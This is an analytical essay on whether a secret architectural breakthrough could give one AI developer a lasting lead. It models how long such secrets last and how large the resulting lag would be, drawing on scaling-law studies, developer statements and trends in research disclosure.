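# Whether a secret architectural breakthrough could give one AI developer a durable lead

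## What an architectural lead is and what would end it

An architectural lead is the advantage an AI developer has when it can train its models with a better network design than its rivals can. Frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the best current capability, also compete on chips, data and staff. A design differs from these because a rival that learns it can use it without taking anything away from the company that had it first. The lead therefore lasts only as long as rivals don't know the design.

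Companies guard this sort of knowledge. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examines how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions covered confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

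### Architecture, and what surrounds it

A neural network is a very long calculation. Training sets the values of its adjustable numbers, called model weights. The architecture is the plan of the calculation: its layers, how they connect and how information moves between them.

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, shows what a change of architecture involves. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it for machine translation. The recurrent networks that dominated the field until then read a text one position at a time. Each step needed the result of the step before, so a computer could not work on all parts of a text at once. The transformer drops that chain. Every token (a word or piece of a word) produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network compares its query with the keys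 of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols, with d the length of a key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model can now relate any token to any other in a single step, and the chips can process the whole text in parallel, but the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. The larger transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, two points above the best earlier system. Training it took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the earlier system, which combined several models.

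Everything else in that experiment could have been different and the result would still have been a transformer. The training data were 4.5 million pairs of sentences, and the compute was eight Nvidia chips running for three and a half days. The training method was a standard optimiser with a learning rate that rose for the first 4,000 steps and then fell. This training produced the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include architecture, training methods and ways of cleaning data, but not compute, raw datasets or weights. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it immediately, while someone who obtains its architecture must still train a model with their own chips, data and engineers, but can use the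 idea again in every later generation. The boundary is a little blurred, since weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

### How to say that one architecture is better

The usual measure is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to the next token, "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token in a test text. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

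Developers rarely publish their pretraining loss. OpenAI did so in November 2026, and its chief scientist conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Cotra and Denain used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the chart plots loss against date, so it cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute.

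Loss also measures only part of what makes a model good. It does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's own numbers, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about half as fast as the best scores among such models. A rival with an inferior architecture might therefore keep up for some time through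 better training after pretraining.

Loss figures don't translate easily into money or months. Compute does, and two further terms make the conversion.

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement in method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined it for techniques that developers apply after pretraining, but the recipe works for architectures too:

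1. Train a model the old way with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Train one the new way with the same C and measure that.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would have needed to reach the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes effective compute as training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but would have needed 10²⁶ to reach the same performance with last year's methods. The efficiency gain is about 3, and the effective compute, relative to last year's methods, is 10²⁶.

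The gain need not be one fixed number. A common scaling law, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, take as their starting point, has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the amount of training data, and E a floor that no model can get below. If a new architecture lowers only the constants A and B, it saves the same factor of compute at every size. If it raises the exponents, the saving grows as the training runs grow. The transformer seems to have done the latter. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared it with the LSTM, an older recurrent design, in models of under 30 million weights. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. So "ten times better" means little until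 someone says at what scale, and for a secret architecture only the owner can plot both curves.

### Lag and persistence

"A durable lead" covers two separate quantities. Lag is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Persistence is how long the leader's method stays unavailable to rivals.

A rough formula converts a compute-equivalent gain into a rival's lag. Suppose the companies are otherwise equal, the new method multiplies effective compute by g, and a rival without it multiplies its own effective compute by r each year. The rival then reaches the leader's present level in ln g / ln r years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about threefold a year from better methods and fivefold from larger training runs, which makes r about 15. A tenfold gain would then put the rival about ten months behind.

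That figure is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, one source of the threefold estimate, found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, also counts later training, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in training runs, the ten months would shrink to five or six. Some of that faster catching up may come from copying the leaders, in which case the estimate already includes part of what would end a lead.

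Suppose one company finds an architecture with a tenfold gain, and a rival learns of it after three months and needs another three to train a model on it. The company's lead is ten months in size but lasts only six. Suppose another company finds a trick worth a factor of 1.5, which by the same formula is a lead of under two months, and nobody else finds it for four years. Rivals stay that far behind the whole time, because whenever they reach the company's earlier level, it has moved on. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the same pattern for spending, where the largest investor reaches a capability first and is well past it by the time a smaller one gets there.

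A lead can also end without the secret leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the "shelf life" of an insight as limited by the time until someone else discovers it and the time until something better supersedes it. A rival with ten times the chips can match a tenfold gain without learning the method.

### The ways out, and a simple model of them

A diffusion channel is a route by which a method, or its benefits, reaches rivals. There are six main ones:

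- Publication is the leader's own doing: its researchers describe the method in a paper, as Google's did with the transformer.
- Leaks and espionage run from careless talk at a party to theft by a foreign state.
- Staff movement carries the method to a rival in the head of someone who has changed jobs.
- Inference from behaviour means that outsiders work out the design from what they can observe, such as a model's answers and its speed.
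- Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, gives a rival some of the leader's capability without the method.
- Independent discovery happens when another group working on the same problem arrives at the same idea.

Suppose each channel has a steady yearly rate, so that over a short stretch of time the chance of escape is the rate multiplied by the time. The secret survives only if it survives every channel. With independent channels those chances multiply, which means the rates simply add up to a total, h. The chance that the secret lasts T years is then

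S(T) = exp(−hT)

and its median life is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h.

| Total yearly rate h | Median life | Chance of lasting 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1 | 8 months | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 months | 14% | 2% | under 0.01% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured h for an AI architecture, but they help show how much a given precaution could extend a lead. Suppose leaks contribute 0.2, staff movement 0.3, inference 0.1 and independent discovery 0.4, for a total of 1. Even if a company stopped every departing employee from passing anything on, h would fall only to 0.7 and the median lead would grow from eight months to twelve, because the other channels would stay open.

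The value of h depends on two choices. The first is to stop measuring when the first rival gets the method, which makes h depend heavily on the number of rivals. Five competitors with a rate of 0.2 each give a total of 1. The second is whether to count distillation, which shortens the lag but leaves the secret intact. It belongs in h only if the question is how long the lead lasts, and only if the copied capability is enough to end it.

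The model's worst simplification is probably that it treats the channels as independent, when they are correlated. A rumour that the leader has changed its attention mechanism is a leak, and it also raises the rate of independent discovery, because every other laboratory then knows where to look. A company with strict security will tend to have low rates on several channels together. One result, which the table does not show, is that uncertainty about h makes very long-lived secrets a good deal more likely than a single best guess would suggest. If h is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2, the chance of five years of secrecy is 18%, whereas putting the average of 1.1 into the formula gives 0.4%.

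Rates also change over time. Outsiders can hardly start inferring the method or distilling the model before the company lets them use it, and each colleague who learns the method adds to the number of people who might leave with it. A secret that is safe in its first six months may therefore be in much more danger in the next six. When h varies, hT in the formula becomes the total of h accumulated up to year T.

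### Two versions of the question

The weak form of the question is whether a secret architecture could give a company a commercial lead of a year or two. The company has at least even odds of keeping the method to itself for two years only if h is about 0.35 or less. The lag must also be big enough for customers to notice, which the persistence formula does not measure.

The strong form of the question is whether a breakthrough could bring lasting dominance. At the extreme, this would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the Situational Awareness essay series on the race to advanced AI, argues that the stakes are very high, though more between states than between companies. It predicts that algorithmic breakthroughs will soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100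 times larger. It also says that anyone who wanted such secrets at the time of writing could "just go to any SF party". Together, these claims describe a very large lag with almost no persistence.

Secrecy alone would have to be extraordinary to deliver the strong form. A 50% chance of keeping a method secret for twenty years requires an h of about 0.035, or an average of one escape every 29 years across all channels and rivals. The version worth taking seriously needs much less secrecy, because the leader uses a short head start to gain an advantage that outlasts the secret, such as AI systems that speed up its own research faster than rivals can close the gap.

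## How large a lead one architecture could give

If a rival has effective compute E, a leader whose method is worth a factor of g has gE. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, it reaches the leader's starting position after t years, when rᵗ = g, so the lag in years is ln g / ln r. If the rival's effective compute triples each year, a threefold gain for the leader puts the rival 12 months behind, and a tenfold gain puts it about 25 months behind. If the rival's effective compute grows ninefold a year, because its training runs and its methods each improve threefold, the tenfold gain puts it about 13 months behind. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gain, a hundredfold gain gives only twice the lag of a tenfold one.

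### How fast the followers are moving

Compute is growing somewhat faster than in those examples. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These aren't exactly the growth rates of training compute, because the spending also covers research and serving customers, and a dollar buys more computation each year. But they are close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

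*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast methods improve: the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last estimate takes the five- to tenfold yearly fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score and removes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about 4.5-fold a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold a year and guesses that companies get this figure by reading a new model's performance off last year's scaling curve.

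The table gives the lag in months for several values of r.

| Gain from the method | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 15 | r = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 17 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 34 | 20 | 15 |

A rival that can't get more chips and relies on better methods might have an r of 3. One that keeps adding chips but finds no better methods would have an r of about 5. RAND's estimates for compute and methods together give an r of 15. Fourfold growth in compute combined with the rumoured tenfold improvement in methods gives 40.

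r has to describe the rival without the secret method, so 15 is not a safe default. If most later improvements only work on top of the new architecture, the rival can't use those either, and its r drops towards 5. The same tenfold gain then gives a lead of 17 months instead of 10.

### What the transformer was worth

The best-studied case is the transformer. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, with an extra term that allowed transformers a proportionally lower loss. In this fit, the transformer cut the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum by 4.6%. They estimated that a model of another design would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up that difference (median estimate, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7).

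They equate this with nearly two years of progress in methods, which is how far behind a rival would be if its training runs never grew. At r = 15, the lag would be about nine months, with an interval of five to seventeen months. If this estimate is right, a secret as important as the past decade's most important architecture might give a lead of less than a year today.

This estimate may well be too low. Ho and colleagues point out that their tests did not control for text length, and transformers probably do relatively better on long texts. They also cite an earlier comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves for the transformer and the LSTM to 2017 training budgets and found a gain of about 77-fold. At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, an early version of the transformer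 was already worth 352 times the compute of an LSTM. With r = 15, gains of 77-fold and 352-fold correspond to lags of 19 and 26 months.

The two groups disagree mainly because they set up the problem differently. The main model of Ho and colleagues gives every architecture the same exponents, so the transformer's gain barely changes with the size of the training run (6.6 at 10²² operations, 7.2 at 10²⁵). Gundlach and colleagues let the exponents differ, which seems closer to how these architectures behave, but the exact multipliers are not very reliable. The curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, so reaching 2023 budgets means extrapolating about a millionfold. Gundlach and colleagues also put the total gain from all methods between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360 in one version of the paper and 6,930 in the conference abstract.

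### Gains that grow with scale

Most changes to the design of language models have brought small gains. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer and swapped out one component at a time, including the activation functions, normalisation and optimiser. Most of these changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. When they reverted four post-2017 components together, the scaling exponent hardly changed.

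Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% by itself. The other change is the "Chinchilla" correction, in which developers began growing the training data in step with the model instead of putting most of the extra compute into a bigger model. It is worth a factor of 3.7. Both changes give larger gains as compute increases.

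The lead from a secret of this kind grows without further invention. Along the historical trend in compute, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows about 63% a year because training runs get bigger. At r = 15, that adds about two months to the lag each year. If the gain started at tenfold, a lag of ten months, the lag would be more than fourteen months two years later, as long as the rival stayed with the old design.

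The same idea is therefore also worth more to a rich company than to a poor one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the whole decade of progress in methods may have been worth only a factor of 20. A small laboratory that learned a frontier developer's architecture might gain little from it, so the main threat to the developer's lead would come from the few rivals that could train at a similar scale.

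Small tests can miss a method whose benefit grows with scale. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might save 10% of compute at 10²⁰ operations and reduce the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A researcher running only the small test could easily attribute the 10% saving to luck or better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse at small scale and help only at larger scale. The inventor has to run large experiments before knowing how useful the method is, which favours the developer with the most chips for experiments. But a rival that hears a rumour about the method and tests it only at small scale may also dismiss it.

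### Private advantages across 809 models

A single architecture is only one way for a company to be more efficient than its competitors. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure private advantages of every kind. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with an estimate of each model's training compute C and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With y as the score after a correction for guessing, their regression is

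ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + company + residual

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures progress that everyone shares, the company term captures a developer's lasting advantage, and the residual captures whatever is peculiar to one model. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. Dividing any other term by β converts it to an equivalent increase in compute, measured in powers of ten. For example, the period term is 0.692 higher for models from the last period than for those from the first. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so shared progress was worth as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

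They then split the variation in scores with a Shapley decomposition, which credits each factor with its average contribution to the fit over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among major developers. Company effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explained 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% was unexplained.

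The well-known result that scale explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues used the regression to divide up the scores of the best model in the first period and the best in the last, and attributed 77% of the earlier model's score and 88% of the later one's to compute. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%. The table shows the changes in log-odds, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

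| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Residual | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The company effect at the frontier, measured as the difference between Meta and OpenAI, is equivalent to about 2.2 times the compute, or three to four months at r = 15. Private advantages were much larger among small models. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with company effects and shared progress contributing about equally. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek's compute went 2.3 times as far and Microsoft's 60.5 times. Company effects mattered somewhat more on a test of hard mathematics problems, but compute still explained about three quarters of performance at the frontier.

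These results are evidence against a large, lasting private advantage among the top developers before March 2025, but there are several reasons not to rely on them too heavily.

The frontier comparison starts from a weak baseline. Llama 2 was the best model in the sample's first period, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, whereas compute growing 4.1-fold a year would have increased only about tenfold between the two releases. The comparison therefore mixes the growth of the frontier with the gap between a mid-sized open model and a much larger proprietary one.

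OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The change in the residual, −1.3, is equivalent to using more than 40 times as much compute as necessary. GPT-4.5 may have been that inefficient, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same pattern. Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the models that depended on such estimates, and scale still dominated. This supports the finding about scale in general, but the rerun excluded large proprietary models, where a secret architecture would most likely be.

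The company effects for the leading closed developers are also very imprecise. The coefficients imply that OpenAI's compute was about 10 times as effective as a small developer's, and Anthropic's about 9 times, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients, so the data are compatible with both no advantage and a huge one.

Some private advantages would not appear as company effects even with perfect data. Each company gets one fixed effect for the whole period, so a breakthrough halfway through ends up largely in the residual. All companies share one β, so if a company's architecture helps only at large scale, the regression will attribute much of the benefit to compute. The company effect can also overstate an architectural advantage, since it includes good datasets and help from larger "teacher" models, whose compute is not counted in the small model's total. The study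 also leaves out reasoning models, since it had no data on the compute they use while answering. This is a large omission, because an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite suggests that switching to reasoning is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026 two of Anthropic's co-founders gave a very different account. Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning.

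The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that progress in algorithms had been the main source of capability growth over the past few years. In the same article, which also contains the company's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

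Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sides count different things. Mertens and colleagues looked at models up to March 2025 that had no reasoning training. Kaplan was talking about finished products, which also benefit from reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. Both compute figures also leave out the experiments that led to the final training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

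Some real disagreement remains, because "the past few years" overlaps with the period of the regression, and Mertens and colleagues expected frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth slowed. In 2026 Anthropic released frontier models that used less than a fortieth of the compute that the study assigned to GPT-4.5. Even if that assignment was several times too high, methods must have improved a great deal in under two years. The word "most" is still compatible with some contribution from scale. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suspects that the largest Claude models exceeded 10²⁶ operations and guesses that methods new in 2026 contributed about a factor of 3.

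The evidence for 2026 supports Kaplan's view on the importance of methods, but it doesn't show that the methods are private. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling much faster in early 2026, as one would expect if several companies were finding similar improvements. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, but acknowledges that Anthropic can't see their data. Outsiders can't check this either, because developers don't publish the compute used for each model. The two statements also don't separate the effect of architecture from that of better data or better reinforcement learning.

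### One large idea or many small ones

A tenfold private advantage could come from a single architecture or from ten tricks that each give a factor of 1.26. Rivals start equally far behind in either case, but the lead erodes differently.

In the previous section's model of secrecy, with a total escape rate of h = 1 per year for each secret, the average lag remaining after a year is 37% of the original, whether the lead comes from one idea or from the ten tricks escaping independently. With one idea, there is a 63% chance that a rival has everything, and otherwise it has nothing. With ten tricks, the rival will typically have about six, and the chance that it has all ten is only 1%. The leader will meanwhile have found some new ones. A company can therefore hold a fairly steady lead of a few months with tricks that each stay secret only briefly, while the lead from one big idea tends to end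 all at once.

A single breakthrough is also easier to explain to a rival than a collection of small tricks. Someone can explain the main idea of the transformer in a few minutes, and a competent team can work out much of the rest. Ten small tricks require ten explanations, plus the knowledge of how to make them work together. But Gundlach and colleagues found that combining their changes from the LSTM onwards gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. If tricks overlap this much, a rival that copies half of them may get more than half of the benefit.

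According to Gundlach and colleagues, architectures have improved in rare, large steps. Reasoning training may have been another large step, though it isn't an architecture. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the capability index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reasoning training caused both speedups.

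Other evidence points towards accumulated know-how. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the model designs and training data of 2019 with more recent ones. They say a naive reading of their result is that better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Specialisation and experiments explain some of that spread, but it is hard to reconcile with a single secret technique that improves all of a company's models. A frontier developer's private advantage is probably made up of many modest improvements, with a small chance of something much bigger.

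### Buying level with more compute

A rival that can't find the method can try to outspend it. Since r already includes the ordinary growth of the rival's training runs, the rival has to increase its compute faster than planned. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year needs 20 months to increase it tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so a tenfold increase at once would bring a budget of that size to about $400 billion a year.

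Reassigning existing chips is quicker than adding new ones. A company that normally uses a tenth of its compute for its largest training run could triple that share for a few months and offset a rival's threefold efficiency gain. Offsetting a tenfold gain would take all its compute, so it would have to stop its research and turn away its customers. This response is easier when frontier runs use fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because a large developer could probably carry out a run several times that size. However, the leader can also shift more of its chips to its largest run and restore the gap.

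Under the Chinchilla rule, a rival that used ten times the training compute to match the leader's capability would train a model with about 3.2 times as many weights on 3.2 times as much data. It would have to find the extra data, and its model would need roughly three times the computation for each token it served. The rival could reduce that computation by training a smaller model for longer, but this would take still more training compute.

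Catching up by buying more compute works best when the leader's architecture gives a fixed twofold or threefold gain in compute efficiency. If the gain grows with scale, the rival needs a larger multiple of the leader's compute with each new generation. For example, if a method gives a tenfold gain today and that gain grows 63% a year, the rival will need about 27 times the leader's compute two years from now.

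## What developers publish and what they now withhold

A rival doesn't have to outspend the leader if the leader publishes its method. Unlike the other diffusion channels, publication happens when the company chooses. In the simple model of secrecy, the chance that rivals learn the method this way is zero until the paper comes out and close to one afterwards.

### What a rival learns from a paper

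The transformer paper contained far more than the idea of attention. Vaswani and colleagues gave the number of layers, the width of the network, the optimiser's settings and the formula for the learning rate, and they linked to their training code. They also reported how changes to the design affected the results. A version with one attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) scored 0.9 points below the best setting, and too many heads also lowered the score. Learned position markers worked about as well as the fixed ones they had chosen. Results like these save a rival from running many experiments, including ones that would have failed.

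A competitor could also check the main result with little compute, since the smaller model took 12 hours to train on eight chips. Competitors can't do this for a method that helps only at large scale, so the most valuable part of a paper on such a method may be the evidence that a large training run has already worked.

OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* describes the model as one that "largely follows the original transformer work". OpenAI's researchers used only the decoder, the half of the design that produces text, as an earlier paper had done. They also switched to learned position markers, which Google's researchers had already found did not hurt performance. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tasks. Adopting the transformer probably took less than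 the year between the two papers, because the OpenAI team also had to work out how to pretrain the model and adapt it to each task.

A published method can be harder to adopt for very large models, because a paper doesn't give a rival all the staff it needs. In the interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the investor and podcast host Alessio Fanelli points out that a developer needs systems engineers and hardware specialists as well as people who understand the algorithm.

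### From full disclosure to embargoes

By March 2023 OpenAI had stopped describing its main models in detail. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Since both reasons led to the same omissions, outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

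OpenAI did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also published GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. A competitor could conclude that transformers kept improving at this scale and that small runs could guide large ones, but couldn't learn what OpenAI had changed in the design.

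Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the newspaper found that researchers had particular trouble publishing work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

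If a developer waits six months to publish a new method and a rival then needs three more to train a model with it, the developer has the method to itself for nine months. In the earlier example, a tenfold gain put a rival about ten months behind, so a six-month embargo could protect most of the initial head start and still let the researchers publish. But a company that keeps the method secret for good can hold the same advantage in each later generation of models.

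### What the leading developers disclose in 2026

The leading American developers now say very little about their designs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 points in 2024 to about 40. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37, while Anthropic and Google lost 5 and 6. Some of the fall comes from stricter scoring, because the researchers replaced many indicators and made others harder to satisfy. The total also covers matters such as usage policies, which would tell a rival little about a model's architecture.

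Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Mistral scored zero on the part of the index about the model itself, which includes an indicator for the model's size, components and architecture. Anthropic is not on that list, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, names it alongside OpenAI and Google as a company that no longer discloses details such as parameter counts and training duration for several of its largest systems.

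Meta let people download the weights of Llama 4, its flagship model in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the company published no technical report. Google published a report on Gemini 2.5 after a long delay. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made only four fully open-source, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index.

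Start-ups also publish few papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues of all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation above $1 billion. They counted papers and preprints on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, and more than half the companies had none. OpenAI's papers received almost 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so it is better evidence of a decline in scientific papers than of a decline in total disclosure.

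Much of what closed developers publish is not about how they build their main models. In the 2024 interview, Fanelli's co-host Shawn Wang said that Anthropic published a lot of research on interpreting the insides of models "but nothing on Claude". The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 are a partial exception, because they show competitors how well a company's methods work but not what the methods are. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was greatly increasing transparency about its pretraining progress.

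### Why companies published, and what secrecy costs them

Publishing used to help companies recruit, because researchers build their careers on papers. Many joined DeepMind because they could do open-ended science there. In 2022 the lab produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha published in Sifted, a European technology news site.

DeepMind has since become less attractive to new staff. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder says the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

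The rules are probably not the main cause, though. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which describes its frontier models in any detail. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every departure and OpenAI 5.7. Current and former DeepMind staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers and the chance to own shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A company that withholds its research will lose some candidates who want to publish, but it seems able to replace them if it is successful.

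The wish for outside contributions is also a weaker reason to publish than it was. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) describes an internal memo that the Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote in April 2023. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could win, because independent developers were improving open models so quickly, and that Google's best hope was to learn from outsiders and work with them. Open models did improve a great deal, but the AI Index found in 2026 that the most capable models were the least transparent. A company can also learn from outside work without publishing any of its own.

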